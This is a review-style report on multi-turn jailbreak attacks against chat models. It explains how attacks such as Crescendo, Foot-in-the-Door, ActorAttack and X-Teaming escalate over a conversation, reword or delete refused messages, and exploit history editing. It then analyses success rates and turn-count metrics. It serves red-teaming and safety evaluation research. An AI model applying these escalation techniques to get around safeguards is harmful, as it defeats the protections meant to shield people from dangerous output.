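# Multi-turn jailbreaks that succeed in fewer turns, and the effect of knowing a model's weak contexts in advance

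## What a multi-turn jailbreak is

A jailbreak is one or more messages that get a chat model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. A chat model is a large language model, a program that generates text, that has been tuned to reply to users. A single-turn jailbreak makes the whole attempt in one message. A multi-turn jailbreak spreads it over a conversation. The opening messages make requests the model will answer, and later ones build on its replies until it gives an answer it would have refused at the start. The model under attack is called the target model. In automated attacks, a second language model, called the attacker model, writes the messages.

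### Refusal training

Language models learn from text gathered across the web, so they can reproduce a lot of content that their developers don't want them to. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) summarizes the standard remedy: annotators state which replies they prefer, the developer trains a reward model on those preferences, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model toward replies that score well. This training often gives the model what *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls a refusal mechanism, meaning that the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it.

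How well this works depends on the examples. The leading developers keep their safety data private, but *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, released a public set of about 262,000 prompts with model replies. It contains direct harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, and harmless look-alikes of both. The researchers trained a small Llama 2 model on different parts of the set. With no safety data, the model complied with 71% of the disguised harmful requests in a held-out test. Training on direct requests and their look-alikes lowered that only to 57.5%, though it cut compliance with direct requests on another test from 59.1% to 1.9%. Training on all the data lowered compliance with disguised requests to 1.7%. The look-alikes were needed to keep the model from refusing harmless prompts. A model trained only on the harmful requests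 refused 54.4% of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, compared with 1.6% for the model trained on everything.

So refusal learned from plain requests carries over poorly to disguised ones, and spreading a request over a conversation is another way to disguise it. *Multi-Turn Context Jailbreak Attack on Large Language Models From First Principles* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety data covering long, multi-turn conversations are scarce because they are expensive to build. They are also technically hard to build. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) points out that each message in a multi-turn attack depends on the particular target's last reply, so a fixed list of prompts cannot capture the attack.

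*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) illustrates the gap between single-turn and multi-turn attacks on a model with "circuit breakers", a defense that interferes with the internal activity behind harmful output. Earlier work had found that single-turn attacks succeeded against this defense 3.8% of the time on average. An automated multi-turn attack succeeded 54.2% of the time. The second figure is rough because the researchers found that the scoring model's judgments did not always match their definition of success.

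Some developers have since moved away from plain refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 based on the safety of its output, whereas earlier training focused on the apparent intent of the request. GPT-5 did better than the older o3 on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and its remaining failures were less severe. *ALTSTEER* (2026) places this work in a wider trend toward explanations and safer alternatives, prompted by evidence that refusal can be shallow and brittle. A model trained this way may give a partial, harmless answer where an older one would have declined, which makes it harder to tell from its replies whether an attack is making progress.

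### Why a reply depends on the whole conversation

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token's probability depends on all the text before it. In a chat, that text includes the user's earlier messages and the model's own replies. Cheng, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2024) report in *Leveraging the Context through Multi-Round Interactions for Jailbreaking Attacks* that, in preliminary experiments, models tend to treat their own earlier text as safer than harmful material supplied by the user. When they put all of an attack's questions into one message, without the replies in between, the attack seemed to fail.

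The notation used from here on follows Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, with small changes. Let M be the target model and x the request it would refuse. At turn t the attacker sends a message q_t, and the target returns

r_t = M(H_{t−1}, q_t),

where H_{t−1} is the history, that is, all the messages and replies of turns 1 to t−1 in order. H_0 is empty. After the reply, the pair (q_t, r_t) joins the history, which becomes H_t.

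A judge J, which may be another language model or a simple rule, then scores the reply against the request. The attack has succeeded at turn t if

J(r_t, x) ≥ θ

for some threshold θ. A yes-or-no judge returns 1 or 0, and θ is 1. With a graded judge somebody has to choose the cut-off. Some judges read the whole history H_t, and not only the last reply. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, define a single-turn jailbreak as a search for one prompt that makes the judge return "true". The multi-turn version is a search for a sequence q_1, …, q_T, in which each message may take account of the replies so far.

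Sun and colleagues offer a simple model of why the conversation history helps the attacker. In this model, the target refuses any message that looks more harmful than some limit. They suppose that the limit is higher inside a longer conversation than for an isolated message. They also suppose that the last message can look mild because the history supplies what it leaves out, so that the two together amount to the original request. The model is useful, though they present both points as intuitions and not as measurements.

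### Turns, queries and runs

As a harmless example, suppose a chat model has instructions not to reveal the ending of a detective novel, and a tester checks whether it will. The tester asks about the setting, and the model answers. The tester then asks about the suspects, and the model refuses, so the tester deletes that message and sends a reworded version, which works. When the tester asks about the last chapter, the model replies vaguely, and the tester abandons the conversation. In a new conversation, the tester asks about the detective's methods, then about how they apply to this case, and the model names the culprit.

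A turn is one message and its reply, both kept in the conversation. A query is any message sent to the target, including those later deleted. A run, or attempt, is one conversation from the first message to the last. The tester's first run had three turns and four queries, and the second had two of each. One could truthfully report that the model complied "in two turns", "after six queries" or "in one run out of two".

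The test of circuit breakers described above allowed each run ten turns plus ten "backtracks", in which the attacker withdraws a message and tries again. The attacker may therefore have sent the target about twenty messages in a run counted as ten turns.

### What the attacker can see and edit

This report is mostly about black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only the target's text replies. Zhang and colleagues specify that the attacker has no access to the model's parameters, its hidden states, the scores it assigns to possible next tokens, any separate safety classifiers, or the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). A white-box attack uses access to the model's internals, which in practice requires a model whose weights are available.

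An attacker with black-box access may or may not control the history H. Programs reach a model through an API, an interface for software, and the client often supplies H itself. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the interface is stateless by default, so the client resends the full conversation with every request and may write the earlier assistant messages itself. The model may therefore receive a conversation that never took place. However, Claude models newer than the 4.5 generation reject a request that ends with the opening words of the model's own reply, a technique known as prefilling. Anthropic, in a trial feature, and OpenAI can also store the conversation on their own servers.

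Ordinary chat sites give the user less control over the conversation history than an API does. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, chose a chat interface because it is closer to how most people would misuse a model, and they note that it rules out editing the assistant's earlier replies. Users can sometimes edit their own messages. Russinovich and colleagues did this in ChatGPT and Gemini to reword refused questions, and started a new session where a site didn't allow editing. ChatGPT's controls appear to have tightened since. According to a reply in Bharat_Chourasiya's forum thread *Delete individual messages*, users can delete a whole chat but have no standard way to remove one message. In another thread, *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses Once A New Message*, a user complains that only the latest message can be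 edited. Forum posts are weak evidence for how a product behaves, and the details change often, but an attack that rewrites the history may be easy through an API and impossible on a website running the same model.

### The benchmarks

Researchers test attacks on fixed lists of requests that a model should refuse, and report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests for which the attack succeeds. Five lists recur in this literature, including AdvBench, JailbreakRadar and WildJailbreak. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* introduced AdvBench. JailbreakRadar is the question set from *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). WildJailbreak is the public training set described earlier, which also has a test portion.

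| Benchmark | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 500 strings and 500 behaviors | Harmful text to reproduce; harmful requests written as instructions |
| HarmBench (Mazeika and colleagues) | 510 behaviors | 200 standard requests, 100 that come with background text, 100 on copyright, 110 with images; seven categories of harm |
| JailbreakBench (Chao and colleagues) | 100 harmful and 100 harmless behaviors | Ten categories of misuse, each request paired with a harmless one on the same topic |
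| JailbreakRadar (Chu and colleagues) | 160 questions | Ten questions in each of 16 categories, drawn from the usage policies of five companies |
| WildJailbreak (*WildTeaming at Scale*) | About 262,000 training pairs; 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless test prompts | Direct and disguised requests for training; disguised ones for testing |

The lists overlap. JailbreakBench took 18% of its harmful behaviors from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, and JailbreakRadar also takes some from AdvBench. AdvBench, the oldest of the lists, is repetitive. Chu and colleagues counted 24 queries about bombs in it. Two papers that both name HarmBench may also use different requests. Zhang and colleagues ran 159 of its standard behaviors, while Li and colleagues ran 240 behaviors, including some with background text.

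### From single messages to conversations

Today's automated attacks descend from PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a single-turn method that Chao, Robey and colleagues introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). An attacker model writes a message, the target answers, a judge scores the answer, and the attacker model revises the message based on the result. The attacker model keeps a record of every attempt, but the target sees each new message with no history. PAIR can send up to 90 queries for one request, and each attempt is still a single turn.

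PAIR was novel for its efficiency. A leading white-box attack of the time needed around 256,000 queries per request. Against Vicuna, an open model with weak safeguards, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests with an average of ten queries per success, taking 34 seconds and costing less than three cents. Against GPT-4 it succeeded on 48%, with an average of 23.7 queries per success, and it failed entirely against Claude 2.

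In 2024 attackers began to use the conversation history. In the Contextual Interaction Attack of Cheng and colleagues, an auxiliary model writes a few innocuous-looking questions in advance, and the attacker puts them to the target in order before making the harmful request. On 50 AdvBench requests, hand-picked by the PAIR researchers to remove near-duplicates, it succeeded 86% of the time against GPT-4 and 12% against Claude 2, compared with 62% and 6% for PAIR. Crescendo, from Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft, makes more use of the history, because each new message refers to the target's latest reply. The researchers first carried it out by hand, with at most four attempts per task, and it worked on nearly every combination of task and chat system they tried. Their automated version beat earlier methods by 29 to 61 percentage points on GPT-4.

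Later that year, Li and colleagues tested experienced red teamers, people who attack a system to find its faults, against four defenses that had all held up well against automated single-turn attacks. Up to three people tried each request, with 30 minutes apiece. On the three defenses where a direct comparison was possible, their success rate was between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. On HarmBench, 91.62% of their successes took more than one turn. The study also produced a public dataset of 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 prompts, an average of about 5.4 per conversation.

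The gap can't be credited to the extra turns alone, because the human attackers were also skilled and could change tactics at will. The automated attacks were all single-turn, as the code for Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, was not yet available. A fair test would have limited the same people to a single message, which the researchers suggest as future work.

### Why the number of turns matters

The obvious reason to use fewer turns is cost, which grows faster than the number of turns. The model processes the whole conversation again at each turn, and OpenAI bills earlier messages as input each time, even when its own servers store the conversation. If each message is 100 tokens and each reply is 400, a three-turn conversation uses 1,800 input tokens and a ten-turn one uses 23,500, about thirteen times as many. Developers who test their own models also pay for these extra turns. Running each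 of 159 requests ten times takes up to 15,900 messages at ten turns per run, before any retries, and up to 4,770 at three.

Time matters most when a person carries out the jailbreak. In Li and colleagues' study, red teamers took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average per successful jailbreak, depending on the defense.

Each message also gives the target a chance to refuse and any monitoring system something to flag. In the Contextual Interaction Attack, one flagged question early on is enough to make the attempt fail. If each message carried an independent 5% risk of detection, a three-turn attack would go unnoticed 86% of the time and a ten-turn attack 60%. But a shorter attack probably carries more risk per message, because each message has to cover more ground and so reveals more. Zhang and colleagues observe that many safety mechanisms are most reliable when the harmful intent is explicit and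 contained in a single turn. If the ten-turn attack's risk stayed at 5% per message, the three-turn attack would lose its advantage once its own risk reached about 16% per message.

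## The parts of an iterative attack

PAIR, the single-turn method from 2023, works as a loop of writing, scoring and revising. A multi-turn attack runs a similar loop inside a conversation, which involves more decisions, such as which messages to keep, when to move on and when to abandon the conversation. Most published attacks bundle these decisions into one program, which makes it hard to tell which of them matter. For MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks from interchangeable modules so that they could swap one without changing the rest.

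### The loop

The five modules are strategy (π), message generation (G), evaluation (J, the judge), refinement (U) and flow control (C). In the notation introduced earlier, turn t goes as follows:

q_t = G(π, x, H_{t−1}, e_1, …, e_{t−1})

r_t = M(H_{t−1}, q_t)

e_t = J(r_t, x)

a_t = C(H_t, e_t)

The attacker writes a message, the target replies, the judge returns an evaluation e_t, and flow control picks an action a_t: advance to the next turn, retry the current one, restart the conversation or stop. On a retry, U produces a new version of q_t. The attacker model samples its text at random, so the same inputs can lead to different messages.

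*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 multi-turn methods, describes a more general loop in which the attacker can hold several conversations at once and carry information between them. The simpler loop is enough to describe the five attacks compared here.

### Strategy

The strategy module takes the request and returns guidance for the whole conversation, such as a persona, a harmless-looking purpose or an order of topics. The strategy can be fixed, so that the attacker model gets the same instructions and examples for every request, or it can change, in which case a language model first writes new plans for each request.

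Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, criticise earlier attacks for using fixed strategies, which risk producing much the same conversation every time. Their attack, ActorAttack (later called ActorBreaker), builds each conversation around a different person or thing connected with the request. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, also vary the persona, the setting and the approach. On a measure of how much the plans for one request differ, X-Teaming scored 0.702 and ActorAttack 0.278. More varied plans don't guarantee more successes, though. Zhang and colleagues found that repeated runs of one fixed strategy could do about as well as a list of different ones.

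A strategy can also put its steps in a bad order. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues compared three sequences of preparatory questions, each followed by the same final request. Against Llama-3, questions that grew steadily more harmful succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 46% for questions that stayed mild and 48% for questions in random order. Against two versions of Vicuna, the mild questions did as well as the rising ones, at nearly 100%, but questions in random order succeeded less than 30% of the time. The spacing of the steps also affected how many queries the attack on Llama-3 needed, which ranged from 130 to 625 even with the same number of steps and the same end point.

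### Message generation

This module turns the strategy into the next message. It can draw on the request, the conversation so far and the judge's earlier scores. Some attacks plan all the messages before the conversation starts, while others generate each one in response to the target's last reply.

Planned messages fail when the target's replies differ from what the attacker expected. ActorAttack tries to anticipate the replies by having the attacker model play both sides of the conversation. Ren and colleagues assume that models trained on similar text will give similar answers, so the simulated replies can stand in for the target's.

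Live messages don't depend on this guess, but they require a call to the attacker model at every turn. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed in *SEMA-Auto* that an untrained attacker model also tends to drift from the original request toward harmless ones. The target may then answer every message without the attack getting closer to its goal. The attacker model may also refuse to write the messages because of its own safety training, a problem that Russinovich and colleagues mention.

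Small differences in wording can decide whether an attack succeeds. Russinovich and colleagues tested a three-message conversation about swearing on Llama 2. They estimated a 99.9% chance of compliance when the last message referred to a swear word only as "it", relying on the target's earlier text, and a chance below 1% when the message named the word. This was one example on one model, and they estimated compliance from the likely first word of the reply, but it illustrates why attackers refer back to sensitive content in the conversation instead of restating it.

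### Evaluation

Besides the verdicts and graded scores described earlier, a judge may return a refusal flag or a measure of how similar the reply is to the request. An in-loop judge is one that the attack consults during the conversation. Its errors affect the attack's next steps as well as the final count.

Some judging errors make a successful attack look like a failure. In Russinovich and colleagues' tool, the output of the GPT-4 judge sometimes stated that a reply had completed the task but did not label it a success, on the grounds that doing so would violate the judge's safety rules. They added a second judge to check the first one's reasoning, which removed many of these errors but introduced a few new ones.

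Other errors produce false successes. Feng and colleagues point out that language-model judges give varying verdicts even at the setting meant to make them consistent, so an attack that stops at the first favorable verdict will count some failed replies as successes. If a judge wrongly accepts 3% of failed replies, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success in ten such replies is about 26%.

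Simpler signals can also be wrong. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Attack*, rejected automatic toxicity ratings after a reply that plainly fulfilled a harmful request scored 0.0079. They also rejected searching for phrases of agreement, because a model may begin with "Sure" and then decline. Their attack uses a language model to judge success and a text-similarity score to steer the conversation. The similarity score measures whether a reply is on the right subject, not whether the target is complying.

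### Refinement and flow control

Refinement uses the evaluation of a failed message to write a new version for the same step. Crescendo's attacker model rewords the message. In X-Teaming, a language model critiques the message and then revises it based on the critique. Rahman and colleagues tested how much refinement helps against a Llama-3 model trained to resist multi-turn attacks. The attack succeeded on 70.7% of requests without refinement, 92.7% with at most one revision, 97.6% with at most two, and 90.2% with a limit of either three or four. The percentages fit a test set of 41 requests, in which case the final drop is only three requests and may be due to chance.

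Refinement mainly fails by using up queries on a step the target will never accept, or by softening the message so much that the attack makes no progress even when the target accepts it.

Flow control takes the history and the latest evaluation and returns the next action. Its mistakes are in timing, such as retrying a hopeless step, abandoning a promising conversation or continuing after the target has complied. More turns help up to a point. In the X-Teaming tests, with refinement switched off, the success rate was 19.5% with a limit of two turns, 92.7% with eight and 87.8% with ten. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a long history confuses both models, although the drop from eight turns to ten amounts to only two requests if the test set had 41.

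### One attack, step by step

The invented attack below, like the earlier example, tries to get a chat model to reveal the ending of a detective novel. The judge scores each reply from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (the full answer). The attack advances if the score holds steady or rises. If the score falls, the attack deletes the message and retries once. If the retry also lowers the score, the attack restarts with a new plan. It stops at a score of 5. These are roughly X-Teaming's rules, simplified. A and B are the two plans, and a prime marks a reworded message.

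| Query | Message | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | 2 | Advance |
| 2 | A2 | 1 | Retry |
| 3 | A2′ | 2 | Advance |
| 4 | A3 | 1 | Retry |
| 5 | A3′ | 1 | Restart with plan B |
| 6 | B1 | 2 | Advance |
| 7 | B2 | 3 | Advance |
| 8 | B3 | 5 | Stop |

The successful conversation has three turns, but the attack took two runs, eight queries and eight calls to the judge. In MT-JailBench's version of X-Teaming, the attack advances only when a score beats the best so far. Under that rule, this attack would have restarted with plan B after query 3, because A2′ was already the retry and only matched A1's score.

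### Five attacks compared

**Crescendo** uses one fixed strategy, and its attacker model writes each message during the conversation. The attacker model receives a description of the method, some examples of success, and a log of its earlier questions with summaries of the replies. When the target refuses, the tool deletes the question from the target's history but keeps it in the attacker's log as a record of what didn't work.

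Versions of Crescendo count these deletions differently. In the published pseudocode, a refused question uses up one of the ten rounds in a run, so the separate limit of ten rewordings never takes effect. *PsychoPass* (2026) describes tests with the version in PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit, which limits turns and deletions separately. The tests allowed eight turns and two deletions.

**Chain of Attack** starts with a planned sequence of messages and revises it as the conversation proceeds. At each turn it sends the message twice, once in the conversation and once with no history, and measures how close each reply is to the original request. It advances if the reply in the conversation is closer than both the previous reply and the reply without history. If the reply in the conversation is less close than the previous reply but the reply without history is closer, the history seems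 to be hindering the attack, so it goes back a turn. Otherwise it rewrites the message. Because it sends each message twice, five turns take ten queries even with no retries.

In Yang and colleagues' own tests on one set of 50 requests, this feedback raised the success rate from 28% to 68% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 4% to 28% against Llama 2. Some of that gain may come from the extra messages, since the version without feedback couldn't try again.

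**Foot-in-the-Door** is named after the psychological finding that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Weng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Foot-In-The-Door*, have an assistant model write a series of increasingly harmful messages in advance. If the target refuses one, the attack deletes it and checks the target's last reply that wasn't a refusal. If that reply fell short of what its message asked for, the attack asks the target to revise the reply to match. If the reply was adequate, the refused message was presumably too large a step, and the attack inserts an intermediate one. The attack needed an average of 16 queries per request.

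**ActorAttack** plans three conversations per request, each with a different "actor" and at most five messages. The basic version sends these messages as written, while an optional extension adapts to the target's replies. If the target says it doesn't know the answer, which usually happens at the first message, the attack drops the conversation and starts another. If the target refuses, the attacker model softens the message.

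**X-Teaming** uses language models in four roles: a planner writes the plans, an attacker writes the messages, a verifier scores each reply, and an optimizer revises messages when the score falls. If a plan runs out of steps before the turn limit, the planner extends it. Much of the attack's strength comes from having many plans to try. Against the hardened Llama-3 model, without refinement, it succeeded on 70.7% of requests with ten plans and 97.6% with 40, and 50 plans did no better. Successful attacks took about four turns on average, but Rahman and colleagues report the number of plans used separately.

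| Attack | Strategy | Messages | Trigger for a retry | Trigger for a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Fixed | Live | Refusal | None; ten independent runs per request |
| Chain of Attack | Fixed | Planned, then revised | Similarity to the request fails to rise | None; may go back a turn |
| Foot-in-the-Door | Fixed | Planned, with steps added | Refusal | None; three attempts per request |
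| ActorAttack | Changing | Planned, with optional live changes | Refusal | Target doesn't know the answer |
| X-Teaming | Changing | Live, following a plan | Score falls | Plan fails within the turn limit |

The table describes the original designs, and MT-JailBench's versions differ in some respects. For example, its ActorAttack switches to another actor whenever a whole conversation fails.

### Static, interactive and autonomous attackers

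Feng and colleagues sort attackers by how much they can respond to the target. A static attacker fixes the number of turns and the content of each message before the conversation begins. An interactive attacker chooses each message based on the last reply, and usually relies on an in-loop judge to determine when to stop. An autonomous attacker also reads the replies, but decides for itself whether to continue.

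Some attacks are hard to classify as static or interactive. Feng and colleagues class ActorAttack as static, which fits its basic form but not its optional extension. They class Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door as interactive because both revise their initial plan during the conversation. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes strategies set beforehand from those that respond to the target. It adds that even X-Teaming, though flexible, stays within a range of approaches that people defined in advance, such as role-play.

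A static attack wastes turns because it doesn't adapt to the target's replies. If the target gives the full answer at turn three of a seven-turn plan, the last four messages are unnecessary. They can also lead the target to start refusing again, and a judge that scores only the final reply will then record a failure. If the target refuses at turn two, the later messages build on an answer that it never gave. But a static attack needs no judge during the conversation and no new text from the attacker model, so each turn takes less compute.

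An interactive attacker can avoid these problems, but it uses extra turns on retries and on the judge's mistakes. If the judge misses a success, the attack continues unnecessarily. A small judge may apply a different standard from the final judge, while a large one requires considerable compute at every turn. The published figures also leave out some of the wasted turns. In Feng and colleagues' tests, Chain of Attack averaged 2.7 turns on AdvBench, but that average excludes turns the attack had deleted from the conversation.

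An autonomous attacker runs without an in-loop judge, so it must detect whether the target has complied. It wastes turns if it misses the target's compliance, and it ends the run too early if it mistakes a refusal or a partial answer for success. Untrained models commonly make both errors. SEMA-Auto, the autonomous attacker that Feng and colleagues built, needed special training to keep it from always stopping immediately or never stopping.

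### Which parts matter most

Zhang and colleagues tested which modules make attacks succeed by running an ablation, a test that changes one part of a system at a time, against GPT-4o. They started with Crescendo and replaced its message generation module with the one from each of the other four attacks. They kept the best version, then did the same for refinement and finally for flow control. Every combination had the same limits of five turns and 20 queries, with up to three retries per turn.

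Message generation explained most of the variation in success rate. Crescendo's method was the strongest, and replacing it with any other lowered the success rate substantially. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing messages live may be the reason, since the two attacks that do so, Crescendo and X-Teaming, had the higher success rates. The choice of refinement and flow control made a moderate difference.

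Two experiments by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks work largely because each message prepares for the next. The first compared Foot-in-the-Door with an attacker that kept rewording a refused request in a conversation of similar length. Against GPT-4o, asking directly worked 12% of the time and persistent rewording only 18%, while Foot-in-the-Door worked 71% of the time. The second experiment varied the parts of ActorAttack. Adding actors helped, with diminishing returns, but removing the chain of reasoning that links one message to the next weakened the attack more than cutting the number of actors.

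The MT-JailBench result has limitations. Zhang and colleagues had to simplify the modules to make them interchangeable. ActorAttack had only one actor and X-Teaming only one plan, although both attacks rely on having alternatives. Chain of Attack could no longer go back a turn, and Foot-in-the-Door lost one of its two ways of handling a refusal. The test also covered only one target, and it didn't try most of the possible combinations because each stage built on the winner of the previous one.

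The ablation also compared two kinds of refinement without testing an attack that had none, so its result is compatible with the X-Teaming tests, in which a single revision added 22 percentage points. An attack may gain a lot from being able to retry and much less from how it retries. There are also more failed attempts to fix when the target refuses often, as the hardened Llama-3 model in those tests presumably did.

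Zhang and colleagues then combined Crescendo's message generation with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. The combined attack beat both source attacks on 19 of 21 target models. Plain Crescendo did better on the other two, which were both Claude models.

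## Measuring success per turn and the cost of an attack

Zhang and colleagues ranked their combined attack by success rate, which doesn't measure how many turns and queries each success took. Researchers measure speed in several ways, and the same results can give 1.5 turns per success by one method and 7.8 by another.

### The measures

Suppose an attack makes one run for each of n requests, with a limit of L turns per run. A judge scores every reply, and a run stops at its first success. Let d_t be the number of runs that first succeed at turn t, and n_t the number still unsuccessful just before turn t. Let D be the total number of successes and U the total number of turns. Each run still going at turn t adds one turn to the total, so U = n_1 + n_2 + … + n_L.

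| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | D / n |
| Cumulative success by turn t | F(t) = (d_1 + … + d_t) / n |
| Per-turn success rate | h(t) = d_t / n_t |
| Mean turns among successes | (1·d_1 + 2·d_2 + … + L·d_L) / D |
| Mean turns over all runs | U / n |
| Turns spent per success | U / D |
| Queries per success | All messages sent to the target, including deleted ones, divided by D |
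| Tokens per success | All tokens the models read and write, divided by D |
| ASR@k | Share of requests for which at least one of k runs succeeds |

Cumulative success and the per-turn rate contain the same information, since

1 − F(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)),

but they answer different questions. Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Remember, Retry*, plot cumulative success for an attacker that remembers the messages it has deleted from the target's history. They note that such a curve can't fall, by construction. It therefore climbs or stays level even when the later turns achieve very little, whereas the per-turn rate drops.

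The number of turns spent per success equals the mean number of turns over all runs divided by the attack success rate (ASR). Readers can often calculate it from published figures, as long as the published mean includes failed runs.

### Two attacks compared

Take two invented attacks, A and B, each with 100 requests, a limit of five turns and no retries.

| Turn | A: successes | A: cumulative | A: per-turn rate | B: successes | B: cumulative | B: per-turn rate |
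|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 10.0% | 30 | 30% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 20 | 30% | 22.2% | 10 | 40% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 15 | 45% | 21.4% | 2 | 42% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 10 | 55% | 18.2% | 1 | 43% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 60% | 11.1% | 1 | 44% | 1.8% |

A's rate at turn 3, for example, is 15 successes out of the 70 runs that hadn't succeeded earlier. A took 360 turns in all, with 160 in its successful runs and 200 in its 40 failures, which lasted five turns each. B took 345 turns, with 65 in its successful runs and 280 in its 56 failures.

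| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | 60% | 44% |
| Mean turns among successes | 2.67 | 1.48 |
| Mean turns over all runs | 3.60 | 3.45 |
| Turns spent per success | 6.0 | 7.8 |

B uses about 30% more turns in total than A for each success, because so many of its turns go to runs that fail. It looks almost twice as fast as A if one averages turns over only the successful runs, and slightly faster if one averages over every run.

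That result depends on the limit of five turns. From the third turn on, B used 175 turns to get four successes, or about 44 turns per success. If both attacks stopped after two turns, B would need 4.25 turns per success and A would need 6.3. B works well as a two-turn attack but becomes less efficient when run longer, while A needs the fewest turns per success, 5.7, with a limit of four. The per-turn rate h(t) helps in setting the limit, because 1/h(t) is the number of turns needed for each additional success at turn t.

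### Runs that reach the limit

A failed run shows only that the attack didn't succeed within the turn limit. It might have succeeded with more turns, or it might never have. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored, like the survival time of a patient who is still alive when a medical trial ends.

Leaving these runs out makes an attack look faster than it is, and the distortion grows as the turn limit shrinks. With a limit of two turns, the mean for A's successful runs would drop from 2.67 to 1.67 turns, even though the attack is the same. Counting each failure as five turns is a better measure of the attacker's effort, since the attacker did use those turns, but it gives only a lower bound on how many turns success would take.

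Counting the queries used on failed requests can greatly increase the number of queries per success. PAIR averaged 23.7 queries per success against GPT-4, with a success rate of 48%. If the 23.7 average covers only the successful requests, and each failure used the full allowance of 90 queries, PAIR used about 121 queries in total for each success.

When every failed run goes to the same limit, the cumulative success curve needs no correction. If some runs end early for other reasons, such as a lost connection or a plan that runs out of steps, the usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which calculates h(t) from only the runs still going at turn t and combines the rates with the formula above. It assumes that the runs that ended early would have done about as well as the rest, which is a poor assumption if the attacker gives up on conversations that look unlikely to succeed.

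### Survival analyses of attacks

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times and censored observations. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies it to attacks on agents, which are models that can use software tools. The paper's attack, STING, splits a harmful task into phases and works through them in conversation. It tries up to ten strategies per request, each for up to ten turns, and stops when one completes every phase.

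Time here is the number of strategies tried. The researchers plot a "discovery curve", which is cumulative success by strategy, and treat requests that survive all ten strategies as censored. They also propose a summary number, Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery (RMJD), which is the sum of the curve's values:

RMJD = F(1) + F(2) + … + F(S),

where S is the maximum number of strategies. A higher value means earlier or more frequent success. It is most useful when two attacks end with a similar success rate but get there at different speeds. In other cases it can hide a difference. If one applies it to turns instead of strategies, A scores 2.00 and B scores 1.99, because B's early lead almost exactly offsets its lower final success rate.

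Talokar and colleagues also compare attack languages with a Cox model, which assumes that a factor multiplies the success rate by the same amount at every step. Each request has its own baseline, so a language doesn't look dangerous just because the attack succeeded on easy requests. Against Qwen3-Next, attacks in Telugu succeeded at 0.44 to 0.74 times the English rate (95% interval). Against Gemini 3 Flash, attacks in Urdu succeeded at 1.18 to 2.08 times the English rate (95% interval). GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in any of the six languages.

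The same model would fit A and B poorly. B's per-turn rate is three times A's at turn 1 but about a tenth of A's at turn 4, so no single multiplier fits both turns. This problem is likely in any comparison between an attack that starts strongly and one that builds up slowly.

STING's analysis is also limited in what it can show about speed, because it counts a strategy as one step whether it succeeds in two turns or ten. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) measures time in rounds of conversation, up to eight, but the event it records is a model's first wrong answer under pressure to abandon a correct one, not a successful jailbreak. Its method would suit jailbreaks well because it relates the risk at each round to the difficulty of the question and features of the conversation so far.

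The per-turn success rate can fall because later messages are weaker, or because the easy requests have already succeeded and only the harder ones are left. Suppose half the requests have a 50% chance of success at every turn and the other half have a 2% chance. The success rate among the remaining requests falls from 26% at turn 1 to 18% at turn 2 and 12% at turn 3, even though no request has become harder. This effect may explain part of B's steep decline, but testing that would require running the attack several times on each request.

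### Rules for counting turns and successes

Feng and colleagues report an average of 2.7 turns for Chain of Attack, but this leaves out deleted turns, which can make a large difference. In the pseudocode that Yang and colleagues published, a step back lowers the turn counter by one, even though the attack continues to send messages. A run that advances four times, steps back once and rewrites one message ends with three turns, but it has gone through the loop six times and, at two queries per pass, made 12 queries.

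Novikova and colleagues avoid this problem by counting queries. They allow every attack 20 queries to the target per run, including those it later deletes. In this stricter comparison, a single run of their attack against GPT-4o succeeded on 24.4% of HarmBench requests, while the best of the older attacks reached 15.6% with five runs and up to 100 queries. But the cap covers only queries to the target, and their attack also calls a model to update its memory after each reply, so attacks with equal query budgets can use different amounts of compute.

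The rule for counting successes has an even larger effect. A judge can score only the last reply of a run, or it can score every reply and count the run as a success if any of them qualifies. Feng and colleagues report both, and call the second measure "ASR within T turns". This measure favors long runs because each extra turn is another chance to succeed.

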